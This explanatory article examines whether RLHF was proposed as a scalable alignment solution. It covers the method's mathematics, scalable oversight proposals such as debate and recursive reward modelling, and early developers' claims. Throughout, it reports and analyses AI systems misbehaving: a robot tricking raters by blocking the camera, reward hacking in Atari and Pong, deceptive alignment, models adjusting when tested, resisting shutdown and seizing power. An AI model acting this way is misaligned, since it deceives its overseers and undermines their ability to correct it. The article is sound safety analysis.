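# Was RLHF ever proposed as a scalable solution to AI alignment?

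## How RLHF works and what the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the system learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational technique of the current era in AI alignment, used at all of the leading laboratories. The dispute is about what the method was for. Critics say that RLHF is the laboratories' plan for keeping very capable AI systems in line with human wishes, and that the plan must fail once those systems do things human raters cannot judge. Several of RLHF's developers answer that it was a necessary first step towards the stronger methods of supervision they had in mind.

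Part of this is common ground. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that RLHF works pretty well for current models, but that everyone working on it acknowledges it probably won't extend to superhuman ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual reason, that people cannot give accurate feedback on work sufficiently far beyond their own skills. The disagreement is mostly over what the developers proposed and how soon this limit will matter.

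Alignment, in this literature, means getting an AI system to do what people intend. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes the most ambitious version as making a superintelligence that does what we ask in the way we mean it. The difficulty is specifying what we mean. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that nobody can write down a formal definition of a helpful answer. People can still rank ten answers by helpfulness, and RLHF trains on such rankings instead of a definition.

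### From comparisons to a trained model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three stages: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy. The policy is the AI system being trained, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. In practice, developers repeat these stages several times. The paper credits a 2017 paper with making the procedure standard.

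Before the loop starts, chatbot developers fine-tune the language model on example answers until it responds to questions, because a model trained only on web text just continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, counts this fine-tuning as a separate step. He gives rough data sizes for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe others copied: 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the final reinforcement learning. Part of the method's appeal is that it needs so little data compared with the original training on web text.

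**Collecting comparisons.** A rater sees a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. Raters could write example answers instead, but judging is easier, and people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written the better one. Lambert's *Lecture 8* illustrates this with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish, where there is no correct poem to train on, only a preference between the two. Some laboratories ask for more detail (Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale), but nearly everyone then reduces the result to one chosen answer and one rejected answer.

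**Fitting the reward model.** Engineers usually take a copy of the language model and give it a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward. They connect rewards to choices with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

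Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the predictions.

Fitting adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices raters made. The loss on each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and each training step changes the model to reduce it. If the model scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31; if it scores the chosen answer 1 lower, the loss is about 1.31. The loss has no term for whether the chosen answer was true, so a rater's mistake enters it in the same way as a careful verdict.

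The formula also assumes that a single scale can represent people's preferences, but often it can't. According to Lambert, preferences change with framing and over time, combine tone, honesty and length into one verdict, and can be circular on complicated matters. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. The fitted rewards are then a compromise, which the next stage of training uses as its goal.

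**Training the policy.** The system now generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not let this run freely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why: meaningful sequences of words are a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, but the reward model assigns a number to every one of them, sense or nonsense. Push hard enough and the policy lands on gibberish that happens to score well. Training therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Take one prompt, and write p(y) for the probability that the original model gives answer y, and q(y) for the probability under the policy in training. The policy should maximise

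(average of r(y) under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q(y)/p(y)). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new one becomes more likely to produce answers that the old one rarely produced. The developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. In typical implementations, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward arrives once, at the end of an answer, while the penalty accrues with each word fragment.

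This objective has an exact solution:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any policy q, a little rearrangement turns the objective into β log Z minus β times the divergence between q and the distribution just given. Z does not depend on q, and a divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So that distribution is the best available policy.

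In words, the optimal model's probability for each answer is the original model's probability multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with the answer's reward. Real training runs only approximate this optimum. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular variant, direct preference optimization, uses the same equation to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model, though it still depends on the same human choices.

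### What happens when the raters are wrong

Suppose a user asks a question that the model cannot answer. The original model replies "I don't know" with probability 0.9 and gives a confident false answer with probability 0.1. Raters believe the false answer and prefer it to "I don't know", so the reward model learns a reward of 2 for the false answer and 0 for "I don't know". By the pairwise formula, that gap means raters choose the false answer in about 88% of comparisons.

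With β = 1, the weight of "I don't know" is 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9, and the weight of the false answer is 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the false answer a probability of about 45%, up from 10%. With β = 0.5, the false answer's multiplying factor is exp(4), or about 55, and its probability rises to about 86%.

| β | Factor multiplying the false answer, exp(2/β) | Probability of the false answer after training |
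|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 86% |
| 0.2 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% |

One can check the β = 1 row against the objective. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.2 (an average reward of 0.2 with no penalty). Giving the false answer every time scores −0.3 (the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of 2.3). Giving it 45% of the time scores 0.49, which is higher than either.

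Every part of the procedure has worked here. The reward model predicts the raters perfectly and the optimiser finds the true optimum, but the model now misleads people about half the time, up from a tenth, because it was trained for approval and raters preferred the false answer. Casper and colleagues make the general point that the reward model learns from human approval and not from any ground truth about what is desirable, so training can exploit the difference between the two. They add that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that raters may reward the confidence. Lambert likewise notes that preference data can give too much weight to whether an answer is supportive or confident and too little to whether it is accurate.

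The penalty slows the shift, and a large β would nearly stop it, but a large β would also stop the policy from learning anything useful from the raters' correct judgements. Even a smaller bias than the one in the example can cause a large shift if it is consistent and the optimisation is strong enough. If raters prefer the false answer only 60% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.4. The false answer's probability then rises from 10% to 14% with β = 1, and to over 86% with β = 0.1.

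This problem is different from the gibberish that the penalty is meant to prevent. With gibberish, the reward model wrongly predicts what raters would say, and true quality falls while predicted reward rises, which researchers call reward overoptimization. Collecting more comparisons can make the reward model's predictions more accurate, but in the example it would only confirm that raters like the false answer.

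Whether training makes the false answer more or less likely therefore depends on the sign of the reward gap. If the raters had caught the mistake as reliably as they missed it, the gap would be −2, and the same training with β = 1 would have cut the false answer from 10% to about 1.5%. RLHF normally works this way on questions that raters can judge. But *Deep Learning for Physicists* warns that raters who cannot follow a response may mark it down even when it is correct or insightful. If such an answer also started at 10% and had a reward gap of −2, training would cut it to about 1.5% too.

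### Proposals for helping the judge

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too costly or too hard for unaided people to judge. Three proposals for solving it come up throughout the dispute because the developers of RLHF describe it as a step towards them. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, on the theory that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate each new system with help from AI assistants trained in earlier rounds of reward modelling. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts for copies of the current AI system to answer, the system trains on the combined result, and the cycle repeats with the improved system.

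All of these still train an AI system on somebody's evaluation, but they try to improve that evaluation. In the example, this would mean reducing the share of judges who choose the false answer from 88% to below half, where the gap turns negative. Whether they can do this is in dispute. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, quotes the objection that debate and iterated amplification share RLHF's defect, since each rewards what people find convincing and palatable over what is true. The charge against RLHF itself is that training teaches whatever gets the "approve" button pressed, including deception. The objection is right that a judge's approval remains the target, but it has less force if helping judges makes true answers easier to recognise, which experiments can test.

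Some critics worry about deceptive alignment, which better judges would not by themselves prevent. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal it holds. The reward in the formulas above depends only on the answer, so two systems that give the same answers for different reasons receive the same reward, and training cannot favour the honest one. If bad behaviour appears only after deployment, raters never see it in the answers they compare. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and is one of RLHF's main developers, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This alone is not deceptive alignment, because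 a system can adjust to its evaluator without having any further goal, but it makes good behaviour in front of a rater weaker evidence than it used to be about behaviour elsewhere.

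## What "RLHF", "scalable" and "proposed as a solution" can mean

Whether anyone proposed RLHF as a scalable solution depends on which training methods count as RLHF, what "scalable" refers to, and how strong a claim must be to count as proposing a solution. People on both sides use these words in several senses, often without noticing. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris complained in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022) that such conversations conflate many questions, and he answered about ten of them separately.

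### Whose judgement counts as feedback

Shlegeris separated two senses of "RLHF". In the narrow sense, people make the judgements without AI help. The broad sense covers any fine-tuning on evaluations by a person, a person with AI help, or another AI system. He thought the narrow version would probably go badly and the broad version would very likely be part of any good plan, so both critics and supporters of RLHF can quote him accurately.

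| Where the reward comes from | Narrow RLHF? | Broad RLHF? |
|---|---|---|
| A rater compares two answers unaided | Yes | Yes |
| A rater compares them after reading an AI critic's comments | No | Yes |
| Another model grades the answers under written principles | No | Yes |
| A program passes its software tests | No | Only if a person or model also judges the program |

An AI critic changes the quality of the judgement but not the training procedure. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists, among techniques for scalable oversight, a scheme in which people use RLHF to supervise a model while a critique assistant raises points for them to consider, and then supervise the assistant in the same way. The scheme is therefore both a form of RLHF and one of the methods that are supposed to go beyond it.

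The boundary between aided and unaided raters is also blurry. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), the AI risk analyst Ajeya Cotra gives the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. Even this could count as a simple form of amplification, because people can ask it questions. Cotra expected ordinary training to include a little AI assistance of this kind by default.

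When a model does the grading, people contribute only the principles, so "human feedback" describes the method only loosely. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) also counts this arrangement as a type of scalable oversight. It saves human labour but does not guarantee better judgement, since a grading model's mistakes enter the reward just as a human rater's do.

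Software tests are the hardest case. Cotra includes them in what she calls human feedback on diverse tasks, because human evaluators sometimes choose to defer to a compiler or a game score. Shlegeris, by contrast, mentioned training on automated rewards as a possibly worse alternative to narrow RLHF. But he also defended the broad version by saying that training on a reward signal is basically all of machine learning. The commenter davidad pointed out that this defence covers any reward signal, whereas the worry was about training on human approval. Shlegeris agreed that he had conflated an overseer's feedback with rewards in general, though he didn't think it affected the situation much.

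If passing a test counts as feedback from an overseer, then RLHF in the broad sense covers nearly all reinforcement learning, and we learn very little from a prediction that it will be part of a solution. The term is more useful if it covers only cases where a person or a model judges the particular output.

### Scalable in cost and scalable in capability

A method is scalable in cost if developers can use it to train large systems with an affordable amount of human feedback. It is scalable in capability if it still works when the system does things that people cannot reliably judge. RLHF could easily be scalable in one sense but not the other.

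The phrase "scalable oversight" first referred to the time and effort needed to evaluate an AI system's behavior. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its designers want a result that would please the user after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can inspect every training example for that long, so they rely on quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and a robot can pass that one by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper assumes that the designers have a correct way to evaluate the robot, such as consulting a person, but that it takes too long to use often. A summary from the Future of Life Institute (2016), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, likewise described the obstacle as the time and effort needed to give feedback on every action.

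One remedy Amodei and colleagues listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever nobody has evaluated the system. The reward model in RLHF does this. RLHF's central idea was therefore proposed as a form of scalable oversight, in the sense of needing less human evaluation, a year before the 2017 paper that made the procedure standard. Amodei and colleagues hoped that an effective way of learning from occasional rewards might be "a strong first step" towards scalable oversight. RLHF has done well by this standard, as InstructGPT's modest data needs show.

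Paul Christiano, another of the paper's authors, used "scalable" in the capability sense around the same time. In his mid-2010s blog essay *Scalable AI control*, "AI control" means roughly what people now call alignment, and an approach is scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. His first example of an unscalable approach is a reinforcement learning system whose user controls the reward with a button. Christiano thought this would be fine for the systems of the time, but that a world-class AI party planner trained this way would have to produce plans that look good to the user, even when other plans would make a better party. It might also manipulate, deceive or threaten the user to get more reward.

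That button is the simplest precursor of narrow RLHF, and Christiano, one of RLHF's main developers, was already using it as an example of what would not scale. His slides for a 2017 talk, also titled *Scalable AI control*, sketch an alternative in which an expert trains a weak agent, the two work together to find better decisions, and the process repeats.

Later writers shifted the meaning of "scalable oversight" towards supervising more capable systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) starts from designers' limited resources for monitoring a system, but then says that with artificial general intelligence (AGI) the issue is safety rather than data efficiency or human effort, since people may be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant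 skills, and cite the 2016 paper when they introduce the term. Engels (2025), *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, defines it as a process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, without mentioning people. Others, including the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), keep both meanings.

A more recent form of the cost problem is the volume of AI-written code that humans must review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They argue that this volume could overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces anything that experts cannot understand.

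Reducing the number of labels needed can also extend what raters can judge. Suppose a laboratory can pay for 10,000 hours of rating. If training needs a million labels, raters have 36 seconds for each one. If it needs only 10,000, an expert can spend an hour on each and will catch mistakes that a hurried rater misses. JanB, another commenter on Shlegeris's post, expected this to work at least as well as several rounds of debate or recursive reward modelling with lay people judging under time pressure. It stops helping once even the best expert needs more than an hour to judge an output.

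### What counts as proposing a solution

The strongest proposal would be that RLHF is a complete solution, meaning that it would by itself make very capable systems do what people intend. Weaker claims are much easier to find. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues offered the approach as "a research direction", which implies that they thought it was worth pursuing but not that it was already adequate. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI treated RLHF as a component, which it did not expect to be sufficient for aligning AGI but called a "core building block" of the proposals it found most exciting.

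Researchers also study methods they do not recommend, for comparison with better ones. Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could answer hard questions by chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and called this method a trivial baseline. They chose it as an obvious place to start, and said they did not expect it to be the most fruitful approach to safety in the end.

Finally, a method can become the default without anyone having argued that it is adequate. Developers may keep using RLHF because it improves current products, and end up using it on systems that their raters cannot judge. Even if every laboratory uses RLHF, that does not show that anyone proposed it as a complete solution.

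### Four claims

With these distinctions, the dispute breaks up into four claims that can be checked separately:

1. Narrow RLHF is enough to align very capable AI systems.
2. Broad RLHF will be part of any solution.
3. Research that builds on RLHF is a promising route to a solution.
4. Narrow RLHF is what developers will use on very capable systems unless something changes.

There is no contradiction in rejecting the first and accepting the other three.

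Shlegeris gave two kinds of reason to doubt that narrow RLHF is enough. One is what he called oversight problems, where raters cannot supply the right judgement. If raters have no idea which answer is better, they will split evenly, so the reward gap will be zero and training will favour neither answer. Raters who are wrong do more damage, as with the confident false answer in the earlier example. In such cases, Shlegeris wrote, the feedback selects for AI systems that deceive people.

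Shlegeris's other worry, the catastrophe problem, is a form of deceptive alignment and remains even if the feedback is perfect. A model could wait for an opportunity to grab power, and he thought it would probably succeed. He did not think the narrow plan was certain to fail, and he doubted that many alignment researchers were seriously proposing it.

JanB objected that only the oversight problems are specific to RLHF with unaided raters. The catastrophe problem may appear in any reinforcement learning that rewards outputs alone, including recursive reward modelling. Critics who think RLHF is more likely to end in catastrophe than those methods need to explain why, and JanB found that they very rarely do. This is a good point, and it means that the catastrophe problem is not a reason to prefer debate to RLHF unless debate comes with some further safeguard.

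Shlegeris's preferred plan does include one, in which testers look for inputs that make the model behave very badly and developers train on those inputs as well. Cotra questions how far this can go, because a sufficiently capable system might discover a security flaw that no human knows about, infer that its testers could not have planted it, and exploit it without being caught.

**Will broad RLHF be part of any solution?** Shlegeris argued that developers can fine-tune on preferences in many ways, and that he saw no competitive alternative. In reply, davidad suggested that people write formal goals, train a system to achieve them inside a simulation of the real world, then inspect the results and revise the goals. Because the system would not be trained on human approval, training would not push it to fool the inspectors. Another commenter, RobertKirk, answered that nobody knows how to write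 formal goals covering most of what people care about, and that revising the goals until the results look good still creates some pressure to fool the inspectors. davidad did not try to show that the scheme could compete with ordinary training.

Developers can also use an overseer's judgements without training on them, by generating many answers and keeping those that score well. davidad thought this filtering was safer than reinforcement learning. Shlegeris was not convinced, because reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model only reweights that model's answers, as the formula in the previous section shows. LawrenceC then described a case where the two methods differ greatly. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the reward model mistakenly gives one bad sentence 100,000. Developers who pick at random among sentences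 scoring above 99 get the bad one about once in 10,000 tries.

If all the sentences start out equally likely, the formula requires a β of about 11,000 to keep the bad one below 1%. At that setting the best ordinary sentence is only about 1% more likely than the worst ordinary one, so the model has learned almost nothing. Filtering to a demanding standard means generating and discarding enormous numbers of answers, but it is a way of using human judgement that falls outside even the broad sense of RLHF. "Any solution" is also stronger than Shlegeris's own wording, which was that RLHF is "very likely" to be part of good plans.

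**Is research that builds on RLHF promising?** davidad thought this was probably what people mean when they ask whether RLHF is a promising strategy. Shlegeris answered that such research is promising, for example work on recursive oversight or on training against deliberately difficult inputs, and that he expected much of the best alignment work to look like it. davidad objected that Shlegeris had reasoned carefully about the uncontroversial questions, whether narrow RLHF suffices ("of course not") and whether the broad version is useful ("of course yes"), but had given almost no argument on this controversial one. Readers might then find the post more persuasive on this question than it deserved to be.

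Shlegeris replied that he had not meant to defend an easy claim to win credit for a harder one. He said that people do conflate these questions and that some of his other answers were also controversial. This is a fair response to a charge of misleading readers, but it does not include the missing argument.

The case for this research needs evidence that methods built on RLHF can overcome the oversight and catastrophe problems. The claim that broad RLHF will be part of any solution is not such evidence. Shlegeris compared RLHF to backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how to adjust a neural network during training. Backpropagation will probably be part of any alignment plan too, but nobody concludes that research on it will solve alignment. Shlegeris's optimism did not extend to research that merely refines RLHF, which he said he normally did not recommend.

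**Will developers use narrow RLHF by default?** Answering this requires a forecast about companies, which could use the method by default even if no researcher ever defended it as a solution. Cotra explored a similar scenario, in which a company trains a very powerful model on human judgements and automated scores, with only basic precautions against a takeover. She assumed this to work out what would follow, not because she believed it. She concluded that an AI takeover would be more likely than not if companies also raced ahead and the training method proved powerful enough.

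She did give a reason the assumption might come true. Human feedback and ordinary safety work seem able to fix the faults that would stop a company from selling a model, such as making prejudiced remarks or deleting customers' code. A company that has fixed those faults may see no pressing reason to do more.

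## What the developers of RLHF claimed for it, 2015 to 2021

In their main essays and papers from before ChatGPT, several of RLHF's developers wrote that unaided human judgements would not be enough to align very capable AI systems, and none claimed that they would be. The developers did claim that human feedback could become cheap enough to train large systems. In 2018 a group at DeepMind proposed reward modelling, with AI assistants helping the human judges, as a possible route to aligning superhuman systems. Of the documents from these years, theirs comes closest to proposing RLHF as a scalable solution.

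### Christiano's early essays

Paul Christiano began writing about training AI on human evaluations in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI full-time. His essay *Efficient feedback*, on Arbital, dates from around this time and already describes the core of RLHF, a model trained to predict people's scores. Christiano wanted such a model because a system's answers change as it learns, so people would otherwise have to keep scoring them. He also saw an advantage in having people compare answers instead of scoring them. People may want to apply stricter standards as the system improves, making old scores outdated, but a model that predicts which answer is better can stay in use.

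The essay is about the cost of human feedback. Christiano wrote that some scalable approaches to alignment need a great deal of it, and that the cost was already an obstacle to experiments on them. Cheaper feedback would let researchers study methods that might keep working as AI systems become more capable.

Christiano called one such method approval-directed agents. A human operator reviews a small random share of the system's proposed actions and scores each one between −1 and 1. The operator can consult as many AI assistants as necessary, all trained in the same way. This is RLHF only in the broad sense. Christiano worried that even with the assistants, a sufficiently capable system might win approval in unintended ways, such as threatening the operator or compromising the operator's computer.

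The reward-button example in the previous section comes from the same group of essays. Christiano did not mean it as a prediction of disaster, because he guessed that things would turn out fine without any special work on alignment. By the time people could build very capable systems, he thought, they would know how to make them do what people want. He wanted research to help in less lucky cases, so he judged methods on the assumption that AI would improve while people's ways of designing rewards would not. By that test, a method is not scalable if it needs new insights to keep working as AI improves.

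In the slides for his January 2017 talk, Christiano (2017) named the function for training the agent "hopefully_aligned_agent". He listed some of the missing insights, including how to make the learning robust and how to do semi-supervised learning, which means learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The RLHF paper that followed five months later was mainly about learning with few labels.

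### The 2017 experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them access to the score. Instead, a person compared two clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The researchers trained several reward models on these choices and mostly asked about pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed. To allow for mistakes, they assumed a 10% chance that a rater's answer was random.

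On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score after 700 comparisons. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system made substantial progress on most of them. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the same learning algorithm trained on the real score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught behaviours for which they had no score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make.

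Christiano and colleagues wrote about scaling in terms of cost and the size of the task. They wanted a method that "scales to large problems" and needs little feedback, and they reported reducing the human interaction required about a thousandfold. For an Atari game, they estimated $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage, and concluded that reducing feedback further was already bringing diminishing returns. They hoped that learning from preferences would eventually be as easy as learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems could serve complex human values. But they designed the method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour, and did not discuss what to do when people can't. Amodei told an online commenter at the time that they had shown the approach working only in a very limited case.

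The developers published the method's best-known failure. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work, Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray described a simulated robot meant to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. They warned that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct, and that it can produce systems that trick their evaluators.

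The fix worked because someone noticed the trick and knew which visual cue would expose it. The trick was a small example of the problem Christiano had described with the party planner, whose plans only have to look good to the user. The post called techniques like RLHF "a step towards safe AI systems", which is much weaker than claiming they would be enough.

In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described another failure. If people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model could predict high rewards for situations that nobody had judged. One Pong player trained this way hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win points. Leike, Martic and Legg called the results "critical first steps" towards systems that non-experts can teach with little feedback. But they were less satisfied with how much feedback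 the method needed than the joint paper suggests. They wrote that people still had to compare too many clips for it to be practical on real-world problems.

### An unsafe benchmark and a proposal for debate

In March 2018, nine months after the RLHF paper, Christiano used reinforcement learning on learned human judgements as his example of an unsafe system. He called it a benchmark because it would be highly capable but possibly unaligned, and safer designs would have to compete with it. The system plans many steps ahead, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero does, and has a model that predicts what it will observe. People score sequences of actions and predicted observations, and a reward model learns to predict their scores.

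Christiano argued that faithfully optimising this reward would lead to bad outcomes. Once the system's plans become too complicated to follow, people have to judge them by what they expect the sensors to show. Controlling what reaches the sensors is usually easier than making the world good, so the highest-scoring plans may be the ones that deceive people. He also expected some deceptive alignment, because training would probably leave the system with somewhat wrong goals.

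Unlike a chatbot trained with RLHF, the benchmark searches over long sequences of actions, which gives it more opportunity to find plans that only look good, and people give it scores instead of comparing two answers. But in both cases the reward comes from people judging what they see without AI help. So more than four years before ChatGPT, one of RLHF's main developers had rejected the claim that narrow RLHF is enough for very capable systems. He thought his own research had a chance of producing a safe system nearly as capable as the benchmark by combining amplification with ways of making the trained system reliable, but several research problems were still unsolved.

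In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) explained where RLHF stops working. If people can do a task, an AI system can copy them. If they can't do it but can recognise when it is done well, as with the backflip, they can train a system on their preferences. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. They proposed training another system to point out these flaws, letting the first system respond, and continuing until the disagreement comes down to something a person can judge.

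In the simplest version, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements to the judge. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the points that two strong debaters chose to argue over, not everything about both places.

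Irving and colleagues made the comparison with RLHF precise by replacing the human judge with H, a fast computer program that outputs yes or no. In the table, q is the question, each x or y is something an agent says, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Training method | What it can determine | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the judge | H(q) | P |
| Reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
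| A debate with two statements | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A debate with many statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In RLHF, the system only needs to find an answer x that the judge accepts, but in a two-statement debate, x also has to survive every objection y that the opponent could make. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters with the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

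The authors called these results analogies only, because real debaters don't play perfectly and human judges make mistakes. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, an assumption they said needed extensive testing. In their experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating agents chose which pixels to reveal.

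Debate was also meant to reuse part of RLHF. People would not have time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a reward model to predict the verdicts, as in the 2017 paper. This is evidence that in 2018 two of the 2017 paper's authors expected at least some of the stronger methods to build on RLHF.

### Reward modelling as a possible solution

Leike and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in November 2018. Three of the six authors had worked on the 2017 paper. They wanted alignment techniques that would scale with agents' capability, up to superhuman performance in a wide variety of domains, and wrote that any solution which fails to scale with the agents "can only serve as a stopgap". They also wanted aligned agents to be as cheap and effective as other agents, so that nobody would have an incentive to build unaligned ones. They said the solution did not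 have to be perfect, just as physicists could work out how to fly to the moon without a complete theory of gravity.

Their approach, reward modelling, is RLHF with a wider choice of feedback: the reward model can learn from comparisons, demonstrations or other signals from the user. It rests on two assumptions:

1. Reward models can learn what users intend accurately enough. Most people manage to learn what others want, and machine learning had already succeeded with fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.
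2. For many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train agents to do things that they could not do themselves.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may be no easier than finding it. They suggested asking for an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one.

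Originality is a harder case, which Christiano had raised in one of his essays. A judge would have to compare a picture with every existing picture to be sure it is original, even though an artist needs to look at only one to make a derivative picture. The judge could ask the AI system to identify its sources, but if admitting to copying lowers the reward, training will favour explanations that leave the source out.

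**How the recursive scheme works.** Some outcomes are too technical, too complex or too slow to appear for people to judge directly. Leike and colleagues wrote that such tasks "cannot be solved with reward modeling by unaided humans", which again rejects the claim that narrow RLHF is enough. They proposed recursive reward modelling instead:

1. The user trains an agent, A1, with ordinary reward modelling on a task that the user can judge.
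2. A1 helps the user evaluate the work of a more capable agent, A2. It might summarise information, solve part of the problem or help interpret what is happening inside A2.
3. A2's reward model learns from the user's assisted judgements, and A2 trains on the rewards.
4. The user repeats the process, with each new agent helping to evaluate the next.

For example, suppose the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel every time the agent needs feedback would take too long, so the user trains an assistant to summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. These jobs are simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. With the assistant's reports, the user can evaluate a novel much faster, and the novel-writing agent's reward model learns from these evaluations.

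This only works if the assistant covers everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the plot is coherent, for instance, training won't reward the novelist for making it coherent. Leike and colleagues suggested training one agent to propose how to divide up the evaluation and another to point out what the first has missed.

They left open whether mistakes would build up from one agent to the next. Suppose each round introduces new errors in 2% of evaluations, and errors from the previous round cause further ones. If each old error causes half a new one on average, the error rate levels off at about 4%. If each causes one, the rate reaches 20% after ten rounds, and if each causes 1.2, it reaches about 52%. The scheme therefore needs a way to correct old mistakes, such as using several assistants or training agents to look for errors. The researchers argued that if the errors stay bounded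 and each round produces an aligned agent, one could show that the whole series is aligned by induction, the method mathematicians use to prove a statement for all whole numbers.

Leike and colleagues intended reward modelling to be "a one-stop solution for this entire class of safety problems". The class was what they called design specification problems, in which an agent's incentives differ from what its users intend. For example, an agent might have an incentive to stop people switching it off, or to cheat when nobody is supervising it.

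To justify this ambition, they gave a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. If any possible histories of an agent's behaviour avoid these problems, one can define a reward that the agent receives only when its history is among them, and an agent that maximises this reward will behave acceptably. They recognised that the proof does not show that people can teach such a reward to a model, and listed further conditions: the reward model must be able to represent the function, learn it from a practical amount of data and generalise correctly, and the agent must then learn to behave accordingly.

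They also thought the approach's greatest weakness might be that agents could exploit errors in the reward model. In an Atari experiment they reproduced, researchers stopped updating the reward model and trained a new agent on it. The predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed. They added that even a correct reward function might not be enough, because the agent could fail to learn the rewarded behaviour.

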